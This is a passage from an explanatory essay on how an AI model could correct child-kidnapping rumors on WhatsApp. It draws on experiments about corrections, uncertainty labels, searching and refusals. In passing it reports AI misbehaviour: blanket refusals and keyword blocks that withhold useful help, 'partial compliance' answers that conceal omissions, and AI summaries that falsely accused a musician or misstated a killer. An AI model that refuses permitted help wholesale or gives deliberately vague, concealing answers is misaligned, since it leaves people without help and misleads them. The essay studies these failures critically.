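*Discernment* is how much more a person believes true claims than false ones. Jaidka and colleagues scored it from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more accurate ratings, and used the same range for willingness to share the false claims:

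| Group | Discernment right after the correction | Willingness to share false claims | Change in discernment over the next week, relative to no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.21 | 2.70 | – |
| Links | 3.22 | 2.54 | +0.02 |
| Written explanation | 3.23 | 2.56 | −0.01 |
| Chatbot | 3.27 | 2.54 | −0.10 |

Each comparison with the uncorrected group involved about 2,200 people, and the four groups together had more than 4,000. The chatbot's immediate gain in discernment was the largest and the only one that chance could not easily explain (p = 0.023). But it was small, with the chatbot group averaging about a tenth of a standard deviation above the uncorrected group (d = 0.097). A randomly chosen person from the chatbot group would score better than a randomly chosen person from the uncorrected group about 53% of the time.

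The results for sharing are more useful to someone designing a reply about kidnappers. All three corrections reduced people's willingness to share false claims by nearly the same amount (d between −0.11 and −0.12). A few links worked about as well as a five-step conversation, and a frightened parent can read them in seconds. One participant in Singapore complained of waiting two minutes for the chatbot's replies. The reduction was clear in India and Singapore but absent in the United States, where the study ran just before a presidential election. All of these results rely on stated intentions, because the researchers did not observe actual forwarding.

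When participants judged pictures again a week later, without help, the chatbot's advantage had gone. Its users' discernment had fallen by 0.10 points relative to the uncorrected group, more than the 0.06 they had gained. That estimate is uncertain (p = 0.09), so it is weak evidence that the chatbot left people worse off than no correction. The decline was steeper in India on one measure. The other two groups had shown no clear gain in the first place.

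Many of the pictures in the follow-up were new to the participants, so it mainly tested whether people had learned to check photographs themselves, and much less whether they remembered that a particular photograph came from Singapore. Someone who learns where the white-van picture came from may well remember it a week later and still believe the next fake. In Singapore, though, chatbot users did worse than the uncorrected group when they saw a familiar picture again. This suggests they may not have remembered the correction, but the comparison had only 113 people. The follow-up analysis doesn't cover sharing, so it's unclear whether the lower willingness to forward lasted.

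### When fading matters

When a rumor accuses men standing at a bus stand, a correction needs to last only until the danger passes, which may take an afternoon. Suppose, for illustration, that a correction loses half its effect every three days. After six hours it would keep 94% of its strength, so a person it made less willing to forward the warning at ten in the morning would still be less willing at four. It would keep 20% after a week and practically nothing after six weeks. For this kind of rumor, a three-day delay in delivering the correction is a much worse problem than its effect wearing off over the same period.

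The general rumor about child-stealing gangs lasts much longer. Around Rainpada, it spread for weeks before the killings. If corrections fade as quickly as in the example, one sent in May would have had little effect by July unless people had received it again with each new clip. An assistant can repeat a correction whenever somebody asks, but a user who has forgotten the first one may not think to ask again.

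More lasting protection is possible, but it takes a lot of work. In South Africa, the fact-checking organisation Africa Check sent three fact-checks every two weeks for six months to randomly chosen WhatsApp users, some as one-sentence summaries and some as podcasts of six to eight minutes. About 4,500 people completed the study, including a comparison group that got no fact-checks. Those who could also earn money in quizzes about the fact-checks became slightly better (0.06 standard deviations) at telling true stories from false ones that Africa Check had never covered. Without that incentive, people improved very little. The summaries worked at least as well as the podcasts.

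A company could send such messages to volunteers in the months before a familiar rumor usually returns. The person asking about the white van needs a short answer now and can learn how to check photographs later.

### The sender, the source and the format

In a village group, the correction will usually come from another member. *'I Don't Think That's True, Bro!' Social corrections of misinformation in India* (2023), by Badrinathan and Chauchard, tested such replies in an online experiment with 5,100 people. As the researchers explained in ThePrint, an Indian news outlet, corrections that cited credible fact-checks and unsourced ones like the reply in the title reduced belief by about the same amount. They suggested that WhatsApp add a simple way for users to express doubt about a message.

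Later evidence is less encouraging. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2021 experiment in which 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom saw nine Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. Under four of the false posts, some participants saw a short comment saying that the post was false, and others saw the same comment with a link to a fact-check. In India, the comment with a link lowered belief by 0.16 points on a four-point scale, or about 11%, and willingness to share by about 12%. Without the link, both fell by about half as much, and those drops could have been due to chance. The effects were similar or a little smaller in Brazil, and close to zero in the United Kingdom, where few people believed the false posts to begin with.

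Altay and colleagues found no significant difference in any country when they directly compared comments with and without a link, so the Indian result doesn't show that the link made the correction work. Participants also couldn't open the links, although they could see the headline and the name of the news organisation.

Two experiments suggest that citing a source does little to make a correction more persuasive. An assistant should still cite one so that users can check the correction, because the assistant may be wrong, as Grok was about Charlie Kirk's killer.

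*You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (2021) tested corrections on 2,228 people who had said they would share a false story. Whether a correction was direct or hedged, and whether its explanation was simple or detailed, had minimal effect. Designers can therefore choose the wording that best fits the evidence, since an accurate hedge is unlikely to make a correction much less persuasive.

The sender and the format seem to matter more. The Harvard report *Understanding Misinformation on Mobile Instant Messengers (MIMs) in Developing Countries* (2020) describes an experiment that tested 12 versions of a correction in India, Pakistan and Nigeria, with about 950 attentive participants in each country. Participants named a close friend, a relative or an acquaintance who either shared or opposed their politics. They then saw a false story that suited their own politics, followed by a correction that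 they had to imagine came from that person.

*Social Debunking of Misinformation on WhatsApp* (Pasquetto, Jahani and colleagues, 2022) reports that people were more willing to pass on a correction from someone close to them or someone who agreed with them politically, and most willing when the sender was both. However, closeness helped only if they believed the correction. In India and Pakistan, voice messages held people's interest better than text or images and changed more minds, although the effect on beliefs was borderline in Pakistan (p = 0.058). The researchers argue from these results that WhatsApp should help users pass fact-checks to people they are close to.

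An assistant can write a sentence or two for the user to read out in a voice note, so that the group hears the correction from someone it knows. Many users may still refuse to correct the group. In interviews for the Harvard report, most people described correcting others as awkward and said they would do it only with close friends. Some Nigerians said that their culture discourages correcting elders or people of higher status. Asking a question is easier than contradicting someone, so the assistant could offer "Does anyone know whose child it is?" to a user who doesn't dare write "This photo is fake."

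### Could a correction make things worse?

To correct a rumor, the assistant usually has to mention it, and people might remember the rumor but forget that it was false. The experiments give little support to this worry for people who have already seen the message. In the study by Altay and colleagues, average belief in the corrected posts fell in all three countries, and belief in the other posts, true or false, did not change significantly. All three kinds of correction that Jaidka and colleagues tested made people less willing to share.

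The evidence is weaker for people who have not heard the rumor. Some of the thousands of subscribers who received Kubatana's second message had presumably never come across the fake cures, and knowledge rose about as much as it had the week before. But learning about a false cure is less frightening than learning about a kidnapper. Participants in the Harvard report's survey said they had seen false claims invented for the survey about as often as false claims that had really circulated, so they seem to have remembered a familiar theme rather than the details. Similarly, a person who reads a long reply about a white van, two men and a stolen child may later remember only that there was something about a van. This risk is mostly a problem in groups, and the assistant can lower it by starting with the facts about the photograph and leaving out the vivid parts of the warning.

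Identity is a more serious obstacle, though not in every case. The strongest evidence of harm comes from *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, a field experiment with 1,224 people during India's 2019 election. An hour of in-person training in recognising false stories did not help participants on average, and it made supporters of the ruling party worse at spotting false stories that agreed with their views.

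That was a general lesson given during an election campaign, and corrections of particular rumors have done better. Badrinathan and colleagues found that their corrections reduced support for mobs about as much among people who distrusted the other religious group as among people who trusted it. In India, where they interviewed only Hindus, most participants who heard no correction believed the rumors, so the corrections contradicted what many people there believed.

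The exception was the rumor about beef smuggling, a subject closely tied to party politics in northern India. The correction reduced belief in that rumor too, but not support for the attackers. Some people apparently accepted that the accused man had done nothing but approved of the attack on him as much as before. Kidnapping rumors may be easier to correct because, as Jayal notes, the victims don't come from any particular social group. A version about "two Muslim men in a white van" could be much harder to correct.

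The beef story also shows that changing a belief may not change behavior. Badrinathan and colleagues did not ask whether anyone would take part in an attack, because it is hard to ask people about their own part in illegal violence. No experiment can ethically put a crowd in front of a suspected kidnapper to see who joins an attack. The lockdown result from Zimbabwe is the closest substitute, but staying at home is much easier than standing up to one's neighbors.

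A small change in opinion could also have a large effect on a crowd or almost none. Sociologists who model crowds often assume that each person joins once a certain number of others have. Among ten men at the bus stand, the first might attack on his own, the second if one man is already attacking, the third if two are, and so on, so that all ten take part. If a correction persuades the second man to wait until two others have started, the first man attacks alone. If it persuades the tenth man instead, the other nine still attack. An average drop of 10% in support, like the one in Uttar Pradesh, could lead to either outcome.

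### A correction for the white van

Suppose the assistant has traced the photograph in the white-van warning to a car advertisement in Brazil. It has found nothing about a missing child, and the message is about an hour old. It could reply:

> This photo is more than two years old. A car dealer in Brazil used it in an advertisement in March 2024 (link). It can't show who did anything near Station Road this morning, so I'd ask you not to use it to identify anyone. As of 10:40 am, I have found nothing that confirms or rules out that someone took a child. If you know of a missing child or saw something yourself, it's best to call the police on 112. If you want to answer the group, you could say: "That photo is from an old ad in Brazil, so please don't go after anyone because of it. Does anybody know whether a child is missing?"

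The first sentence is only about the photograph. "This message is fake" would be shorter and probably just as persuasive, but many readers would take it to mean that every child is safe. The first sentence also doesn't hedge, because the evidence about the photograph is conclusive.

The second sentence gives the reason, with a date and a link. Jaidka and colleagues recommend showing people the source and the original caption so they can make the comparison themselves. The link also protects the user if the assistant has matched the wrong picture.

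The third sentence, "Please don't use it to identify anyone," follows from the picture's age. The two men in the advertisement are innocent of whatever happened that morning, and so is any electrician in the district who looks like one of them. The sentence protects them all without ruling out that the real kidnappers, if there are any, drove a white van, since the old photograph is no evidence either way.

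The fourth sentence separates the event from the picture. Without it, the reply could mislead even though every statement in it was true. Many people make this distinction themselves, sometimes to hold on to a belief. One Indian participant told the chatbot that "the image can be different" but that the plight of poor workers was the same. He had a point, because a misattributed photograph doesn't settle whether workers are suffering, and a parent could reasonably make the same argument about the van. The assistant will be more credible if it admits this first. The time matters because the sentence may be out of date by noon.

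The fifth sentence gives a worried person something useful to do. If a child really is missing, the police need to hear from witnesses, so the correction should not discourage anyone from calling. India's emergency number is 112, so the assistant would have to change it for users elsewhere.

The last part is for a user who wants to speak up but doesn't want to embarrass the person who sent the warning. It contradicts the photograph without accusing anyone of lying, and ends with a question that somebody in the group may be able to answer. The user can also read it out as a voice note, which may be more persuasive. The assistant can leave this part out if the user only wanted to know about the photograph.

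By evening, the girl's family has found her, and the assistant can also correct the claim about what happened to her. It should first check that she is the child in the warning, not another child from the same town. The reply can then begin, "The girl who went missing near Station Road this morning is safe. Her family found her at her aunt's house." This reply is much closer to the newscasts that reduced support for mobs in India and Pakistan, because it gives people another explanation for why she was missing.

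## Saying that nothing is confirmed

The assistant can't report the girl's return until the evening. For most of the day, it can speak with confidence about the photograph but not about the child. During that time it needs an *uncertainty signal*, a reply in which it tells the user that a claim is neither confirmed nor refuted and explains what people know so far. But "unconfirmed" covers several different situations, and a frightened parent should do something different in each.

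### Four answers that sound alike

"False" means that evidence contradicts the claim, such as when the family has found the girl at her aunt's house. "No evidence found" means that someone looked in certain places and found nothing. "Too early to know" adds that the search would probably have found nothing even if the claim were true, because nobody has had time to write about it. "Sources disagree" means that there is relevant evidence on both sides, such as a neighbor who says a girl is missing and an officer who says that no one has reported a missing girl.

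If it is too early to know, the user can ask again in an hour or phone someone at the bus stand. If sources disagree, it helps more to ask which of them could have known. The neighbor and the officer could both be right if the family has not yet gone to the police.

Fact-checking software usually works with a cruder set of labels. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) uses four (supports, refutes, not enough evidence and conflicting evidence), so "no evidence found" and "too early to know" get the same label. Even with these labels, the models in that study chose "refutes" too often on AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence from the web. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues note in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) that in the second public contest based on AVeriTeC, no system scored above 0.1 on the claims labelled "not enough evidence" or "conflicting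 evidence".

### Why models mix them up

Designers sometimes tell models to treat unconfirmed claims as false. *ClaimCheck* (2025), a fact-checking system for small models, instructs the model to count a claim as refuted if no credible source supports it. Another of its instructions reserves "not enough evidence" for claims on which a thorough search finds nothing relevant, so a model could defend either verdict on the white van. In the invented example of 1,000 warnings, 160 of the 200 real kidnappings had left no trace online after an hour. A model that followed the first instruction would call the warnings about all 160 false.

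*LLMpedia* (2026), which measures how much of a model's encyclopedic knowledge is correct, uses the opposite rule. A claim is "refuted" only if the evidence explicitly contradicts it, and evidence that doesn't mention the claim always counts as "insufficient". Without this rule, according to *LLMpedia*, a model treats the lack of a mention as evidence against the claim, which inflates the number of "false" verdicts.

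That rule is much safer in the first hour, but it goes too far the next day, when an empty search can be strong evidence against a rumor. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell when finding nothing justifies a "no". One question asks whether any paper at a conference has a certain phrase in its title. The model sees a list of titles without the phrase. If the list is the complete index for the conference, the right answer is "no". If it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, or a complete index of only one part of the conference, the right answer is "unknown". The titles are the same each time, so a model can succeed only by noticing what the list covers.

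With no guidance, the three fairly small models in the study wrongly answered "no" to 37%, 41% and 76% of the questions whose answer was unknown. An explanation of the rule reduced this to 27%, 13% and 45%. An added instruction to prefer "unknown" when in doubt reduced these errors further, but it also led to fewer justified "no" answers. One model's unjustified "no" answers fell from 27% to 13%, but it withheld a justified "no" 31% of the time, up from 13%.

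The models did worst when they had to infer from the type of source that a list was incomplete. With the four main versions of the instructions, they got at most 28% of these cases right. Web search has the same problem, because a page of results doesn't show when the nearest reporter lives 60 miles away.

A search can also find related evidence that doesn't settle the claim, such as an article about a missing child in another town. Training can make a model worse at recognising such cases. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained a small verifier on examples in which "not enough information" always came with an empty evidence field. It scored perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but recognised none of 54 cases in which the evidence was related but insufficient, and mostly called those claims supported. Training on related passages instead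 of empty fields raised the share it recognised to 69%. A more modern chat model handled such cases well until the researchers trained it on empty fields too, after which it failed in the same way.

More evidence can make a model too confident even if the decisive piece is missing. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) tested a model on questions that take three linked facts to answer. Given only the first two, the model put its chance of answering correctly at 71%, but it succeeded about 6% of the time. After they trained it on the same questions with different facts missing, its confidence when given only the first two fell to 16%. An assistant that has confirmed the bus stand, the van and a missing child could be similarly overconfident about the two men, although none of those facts connects them with the child.

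Contradictions cause another kind of error. In *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), a model calculating people's taxes declined to answer if a fact was missing. If two facts contradicted each other, it usually gave the answer that would have been right without the contradiction (63% to 76% of the time). A second request, only to check for missing or contradictory facts, caught most of these cases and reduced accuracy on ordinary ones by about five points at most. The same approach should suit an assistant that finds one website reporting a kidnapping and another reporting that the girl is home.

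A model can also answer "not enough information" when it has all the evidence it needs. Pavlíček and colleagues traced 293 claims through a fact-checking system based on one small model. In a version of the test where the evidence was easy to find, the system gave this label to 34 claims that had a definite answer. The model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It chose the label itself for 15 of those 33, and automatic checks overturned its definite verdict for the other 18. One of the 18 was the claim that Labor Day cannot honor workers' contributions. The model found the sentence that refuted this and reasoned correctly, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The checks found no passage supporting that verdict and changed it to "not enough information". A user would have thought the evidence was insufficient, although the label resulted from the model entering the wrong verdict.

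Designers often handle this with a single confidence score, below which the assistant declines to answer. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found that such scores conflate whether the answer is right with whether the question rests on a false assumption. In five models, a score based on the probability of the answer's words distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but it was barely better than chance at identifying Reddit questions that rested on a false assumption. Telling a model to check assumptions first made it challenge sound and unsound questions alike, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. So an instruction to "question the premise" might help with "Which way did the kidnappers go?" but would also make the assistant challenge people reporting a real crime.

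Before the assistant chooses a word to describe the rumor, it seems better to have it write down where it searched, when the event supposedly happened, whether a report would exist by now, and whether any sources conflict. Min and colleagues tried something similar by making models state what the question and the evidence each covered before answering. Compared with just explaining the rule, this helped two of the three models and made the third worse, so a company would have to test it on its own model.

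### How people take "unsure"

The best-known warning against uncertainty signals comes from an experiment with an old model, ChatGPT 3.5. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them false. Some participants also saw the model's assessment of each headline. When the model's assessment of a false headline was uncertain, participants who saw the assessment were nine percentage points more likely to believe the headline than those who saw the headline alone. In a separate group, willingness to share such headlines rose by about ten points.

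ChatGPT was unsure about only two of the false headlines, so an oddity in either could account for much of the effect. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on belief is also wide, from about 2 to 16 points. ChatGPT often began its unsure answers with "It is possible that" before saying it had no information, and participants may have read that opening as a mild endorsement. ChatGPT was also unsure about 13 of the 20 true headlines, so a participant who took "unsure" as a hint that a story was true would have been right for 13 of the 15 headlines it was unsure about.

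DeVerna told PsyPost that the version of ChatGPT was "now outdated". The closest retest with a newer model is He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information…* In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about them and rated them again. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.1 with web search, cited sources, and began each reply with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". Here are the average changes in trust:

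| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |

This time, labeling false headlines "Unverifiable" made people trust them less, with between 60% and 80% of the effect of labeling them "False". That is encouraging for an assistant that can't honestly say "false" yet. But in the first experiment, the label also reduced trust in true headlines, by about two-thirds as much as wrongly labeling them "False" did. If the same happens with true rumors of kidnappings, some parents who read "unconfirmed" will conclude that their children are safe.

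Some of the changes after "Unverifiable" were not statistically significant. The chatbot gave a correct verdict on at least 80% of the headlines, so the "Unverifiable" averages come from relatively few cases. No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some people may have grown more skeptical just from seeing them again. Still, the newer result makes it unlikely that expressing doubt always backfires. Replies that start with a clear label and show sources probably work better than replies that say "It is possible that", though no experiment has compared them directly.

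Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested the effect of an AI system's stated certainty separately from the effect of explaining its uncertainty. They gave 208 people verdicts from the system and asked whether to use each one or do more research. Participants used 63% of the verdicts with high stated certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. A written explanation of why the system was uncertain made no measurable difference to how often they used the verdicts. People reported using the evidence itself most often, in 68% of decisions, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim.

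In earlier studies that gave people links instead, only 10% to 28% clicked. Warren and colleagues put the documents on the same screen, which probably explains much of the difference. An assistant should therefore show the old advertisement with its date next to the forwarded picture, and describe its own doubts briefly. It should also be careful with numbers, because some participants trusted evidence more when they saw that it contained statistics, even though they didn't know where the statistics came from. Telling a parent that there is a 17% chance of a kidnapping would make an invented starting figure seem more reliable than it is.

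### "Search for it yourself"

An uncertain reply often ends by advising the user to look for more information, but searching can make people more likely to believe a false story. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, Nature, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles. In the first, participants whom the researchers encouraged to search online were 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, an increase of 19%.

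In the second experiment, about 1,000 people rated a false article before and after searching. After searching, 17.6% of those who had correctly called it false changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false. The effect was about as large when other people searched for the same articles three to six months later, so allowing time for fact-checks to appear didn't remove it.

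For the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results. The increase in belief occurred mainly among people whose results came from unreliable sites. Aslett and colleagues call a topic a *data void* when searches for it return mostly unreliable sites, and argue that people encounter data voids by copying distinctive words from the false article into the search box. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025), which reanalysed their data, also concludes that how people search matters more than whether they search.

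Searching sometimes helps. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people found misleading videos less credible after looking for information online. One of Aslett's experiments also used articles about COVID-19 but found that searching increased belief, so the topic can't explain the different results. The difference is more likely due to what the searches turned up.

Someone worried about the white van would probably search for "white van Station Road kidnapping" and find any website that had copied the warning. The assistant can avoid the warning's phrases and search for the town's name with "missing child" and "police". It is better to advise the user to phone the school or the tea stall at the bus stand than to search again.

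### When "false" does less harm

Some of the time an assistant has strong but incomplete evidence against an accusation, and has to choose between "false" and "unconfirmed". Either can do harm. Let *p* be the chance that the accusation is true. If it is true, calling it false does harm *M*, because people dismiss a real danger, and calling it unconfirmed does a smaller harm *m*, because a real warning spreads more slowly. If it is false, calling it false does no harm, and calling it unconfirmed does harm *V*, because a false accusation is left standing. The expected harms are:

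"False": *pM*

"Unconfirmed": *pm* + (1 − *p*)*V*

"False" is the better reply when its expected harm is lower, which works out to

*p* / (1 − *p*) < *V* / (*M* − *m*)

If *M* is 100, *m* is 10 and *V* is 3, the right-hand side is 3/90, so "false" is better when *p* is below about 3.2%. These values are invented, and only their ratios matter. The chance that the white-van warning concerned a real kidnapping was 17% when a search found nothing after an hour, and 2.5% when it still found nothing a day later. The assistant should therefore say "unconfirmed" on the first morning and "false" the next day. In a district without a newspaper, the chance was still 13% after a day, so "unconfirmed" would remain the better answer.

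*V* depends on what people are doing with the rumor. It is small if the message names nobody and the town is calm, and much larger if a crowd has gathered around two men.

| *V* | "False" is better below | After an hour (17%) | After a day (2.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| 3 | 3.2% | Unconfirmed | False |
| 10 | 10% | Unconfirmed | False |
| 30 | 25% | False | False |

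The last row is uncomfortable because once *V* passes about 18, an assistant following the formula would tell people that a kidnapping rumor is false when there is a one-in-six chance that it is true. New York's mayor followed the same reasoning in 1968 when he announced that a violent night had been quiet.

The problem comes from giving one verdict on the whole message. *M* is large because a child may be in danger, while the danger to two men makes *V* large. An assistant can protect the men without denying the kidnapping by saying firmly that nothing connects them with a missing child. If that statement prevented two-thirds of the harm, *V* would fall from 30 to 10 and the threshold would drop to 10%, so "unconfirmed" would again be the better word for the kidnapping.

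The formula also leaves out the effect on trust. An assistant that says "false" when a rumor has a 17% chance of being true will be wrong about one time in six, and families who learn of a real kidnapping that it denied will have little reason to believe its next correction. Even at 2.5% it will be wrong one time in 40. The formula doesn't allow for a third reply, such as "Almost certainly false, because the local papers have reported nothing in a day," which is more honest than a bare "false" and probably nearly as useful.

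The formula also treats *p* as known. The 17% depends on the assumption that a fifth of such warnings are real. If fewer than about 4% were real, a search that found nothing in the first hour would bring *p* below 3.2%, and under the formula the assistant would immediately answer "false". A designer who assumes a low figure therefore nearly determines the answer before the assistant searches.

The harms also depend on how people read the reply. If "unsure" makes a false story more believable, as DeVerna and colleagues found, *V* is larger than it looks, which favors "false". If people take "unverifiable" as a polite way of saying "false", as some participants in He and colleagues' study may have done, *V* is smaller, but *m* is closer to *M*. The first change favors "unverifiable" and the second favors "false". If *V* and *M* − *m* both halved, for example, the threshold would stay the same,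 and the choice of word would matter less.

A model or company that ignores *V* will say "unconfirmed" far too often. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) assumes that abstaining carries no penalty, and that wrongly supporting a claim is worse than wrongly refuting it. This may suit a scientist who can wait for another trial. For a rumor, it means that "false" can never score better than "unconfirmed", however strong the evidence. The paper's system also breaks a claim into conditions and refutes the whole claim if the evidence contradicts any critical one. If the designers treated the white-van photograph as critical, the system would refute the rumor solely because the photograph was old, even with a child missing.

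### A reply after one hour

Suppose the user has read the correction about the photograph and writes back at 10:45: "OK, but did someone take a child?" The user has said that the message is about Nashik. The assistant could reply:

> Nobody has confirmed it, and it's too early to rule it out. At 10:45 am I searched in Marathi, Hindi and English for news and police statements about a child missing near Station Road in Nashik today. I found none, but a real case might not be in the news yet. A statement from the police, the child's family or the school would change this answer. If you know anyone who works at the bus stand, they may be able to tell you sooner. Otherwise, you can ask me again after noon. If you know of a missing child, the number to call now is 112. I'm asking you not to stop or follow anyone because of this message. It doesn't show that anyone took a child, or who did. If someone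 did, going after the wrong men would give the people responsible time to get away.

The assistant's opening sentence needs to say both "nobody has confirmed it" and "it's too early to rule it out", because the first alone could sound like a polite denial and the second alone like a warning. The assistant avoids "It is possible that" because almost anything is possible, so the phrase adds only alarm.

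The details of the search help the user judge how much weight to give an empty result. A reader who knows that the local paper publishes only in Urdu, for example, can see if the search left out Urdu sources. The details also make the reply harder to misuse, because a screenshot forwarded at six in the evening still shows that the search was made at 10:45. The assistant should list only searches it has made, and the program can check that list against its log.

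The last sentence is for someone who already believes the warning. That person may not care whether the two men have been wronged, but does want to save the child. The sentence gives them a reason to leave strangers alone that applies even if the kidnapping is real.

If the user asks again at noon and the police have registered a child as missing, the assistant should open with that: "The police say a girl is missing. They haven't said that anyone took her." It should keep the final paragraph, because the user now has more reason to be afraid and still no evidence against anybody.

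## Declining part of a request, and replying when violence may be near

By noon, the user in Nashik may have moved from asking whether anyone took a child to asking who the men are and whose van it is. Answering these questions is dangerous because even a correct reply could lead a crowd to someone's home. A company could avoid the problem by having its assistant refuse every question about an unproven accusation.

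### Refusing everything

An assistant that replies "I can't help with that" can't wrongly confirm or deny a kidnapping rumor. The reply gives a falsely accused person no grounds to sue, and users can't forward a screenshot of it as confirmation from WhatsApp's own AI.

The invented test results for assistants A and B show that the case for refusing is fairly strong. A third assistant that refused all 300 accusations would do 300*r of harm, compared with 10*e* + 15*d* + 80*r* for B. If false endorsements and false denials are equally harmful, refusing everything is better than using B when each such error is more than 8.8 times as bad as a needless refusal. Errors about kidnapping rumors could easily be that harmful.

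But a refusal doesn't help the user judge the rumor, and it can even make the rumor more credible. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 warnings are real, and that the assistant identifies 400 of the 800 false ones as old fakes and refuses to discuss the other 600 warnings. A refused warning then has a 33% chance of being real, up from 20%, so a user would be right to find it more credible after the refusal. Refusing to discuss all 1,000 would prevent this, but it would also withhold 400 useful corrections.

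In April 2024, as India's general election began, Meta tried to block the whole subject by stopping its assistant from answering queries with certain election-related keywords. India TV (2024) reports that Meta confirmed the restriction while the assistant was still in testing. Google had announced limits on election questions to its chatbot Gemini in March, "out of an abundance of caution", according to Infosecurity Magazine. Meta's block did not improve its assistant's political answers. When BOOM, an Indian fact-checking outlet, tested Meta AI after the result came out, the assistant wrote an advertisement for cash payments that the opposition had only promised, featuring a woman who had already used the money to pay for her education.

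A block is easier to defend for an election, which ends on a known date and has an official commission to answer voters' questions, than for kidnapping rumors, which have neither. Blocking the word "child-lifter" would stop users from asking whether a child-lifter warning is fake, but would still let through "Who are these men?"

WhatsApp describes a more gradual approach for Incognito Chat. Its head, Will Cathcart, told reporters that on harmful topics it will steer users toward helpful information if it can, then refuse, and "eventually even just stop interacting with the user completely" (Good Morning America). Steering first suits a kidnapping rumor. Stopping completely could be dangerous, because someone in a crowd might ask three times where the men are and then ask how to help a man who is bleeding. If the assistant has to end a conversation, its final message should include the emergency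 number.

### How people react to refusals

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues showed 480 Americans eight chatbot exchanges each and told them to imagine either a harmless or a malicious reason for asking. Flat refusals scored worst for helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. Refusals that gave a reason or offered related information did somewhat better. The imagined reason for asking had almost no effect on the ratings.

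People disliked "partial compliance" much less than other kinds of refusal. The researchers use this term for a deliberately vague answer that looks cooperative and never admits to leaving anything out. It lowered positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. But it would be a bad choice for accusations. If a user sends a photograph and asks "Is this them?", a general paragraph about how kidnappers operate could easily seem like a yes.

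A *partial refusal* openly declines one part of a request, such as identifying the accused, and answers the rest. It most resembles refusals that give a reason or offer an alternative, so users will probably like it more than a flat refusal but less than a vague answer. User preference is a poor guide to safety, though, because study participants preferred full answers even when imagining a malicious purpose.

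The study supports the worry that people will stop asking after a flat refusal. It did not measure what they believed afterward, so it doesn't show how often they take a refusal as confirmation of the rumor. Participants were also role-playing and reading prewritten answers, and a frightened parent may react more strongly.

Designers may have to deliberately train assistants to give partial refusals. Zheng and colleagues also tested five reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and several ranked flat refusals highest when the user had a malicious motive.

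### What to decline and what to answer

The men in the white-van photograph come from an advertisement in Brazil, so if the assistant searched for their faces among the people of Nashik, every match would be wrong. Even with a genuine photograph, face-matching software that wrongly matched one person in 10,000 would pick out about 100 innocent people in a city of a million, plus the right man if he lives there. The assistant can trace where a picture came from without naming anyone in it.

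The assistant should also decline to find an address. The mob that killed Indrajit Tanti dragged him out of his house. A user who has seen a van's number plate doesn't need to know who owns the van. The assistant can instead help the user write down the plate, the time and the van's direction before the user calls the police, who do need to know the owner.

A man's religion, caste or home state doesn't show whether a child is missing, and mentioning it spreads suspicion from two men to everyone like them. The assistant should not guess any of these from a surname or style of dress. "I don't know, and it wouldn't tell us whether a child is missing" is a better reply than "I can't discuss their religion," which sounds like a cover-up.

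If the user wants an alert to send to every group, the assistant can write one about the child instead of the suspects, once the police or the family have confirmed that a child is missing and the family has agreed:

> Asha, 9, has been missing near Station Road, Nashik, since 8:30 am on 5 December. She was wearing a blue school uniform. If you have seen her, call 112. Please don't stop or question anyone yourself.

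People who read this look for a girl in a blue uniform, and they are more likely to find her than if they looked for strangers in vans.

Questions about names are harder to decline, because a refusal can imply that someone is guilty. "I can't tell you who the kidnapper is" implies that there is a kidnapper and that the assistant knows his name. If the user already has a name, refusing to discuss it leaves the accusation unchallenged. Someone who asked about Tanti on the morning of his death could have received this reply: "Police held him and released him. I've found no evidence that he was involved, though I can't rule it out." That reply contains nothing that could help a mob find him. The assistant should not supply a name the user doesn't already have, and in a group chat it should leave the name out even if the user has it, since many members may not have seen it.

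Refusing is harder to justify when the information is already public. American states publish registers of people convicted of certain sex offences, partly so that parents can check who lives nearby. A parent asking about a new neighbor has a good reason, and a refusal would withhold information she is legally entitled to see. The assistant should direct her to the official register and help her compare the photograph and date of birth with the neighbor's. It should not answer from memory or from a summary of search results.

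One such summary falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google* reports. A First Nation north of Halifax confronted him with it, then cancelled his concert, and later apologised publicly. According to the summary, he was on Canada's national sex offender register, which only the police can search, so the organisers had no easy way to check. MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026 but ended the case on 29 July, 105.9 The Region (2026) reports.

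Now suppose the parent writes that a child has just disappeared and asks where the man on the register lives. The assistant should decline to look up his address and should give her the police number instead. His conviction makes him a more likely suspect than his neighbors, and the police will know about it, but it isn't evidence that he was at the bus stand. Declining protects him only slightly, because she could find the address herself in a minute or two, but with the number she can spend that time calling the police.

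A police notice naming a wanted man is different because officers have decided the public should know his name. The assistant can repeat the notice with its date and a warning not to approach him.

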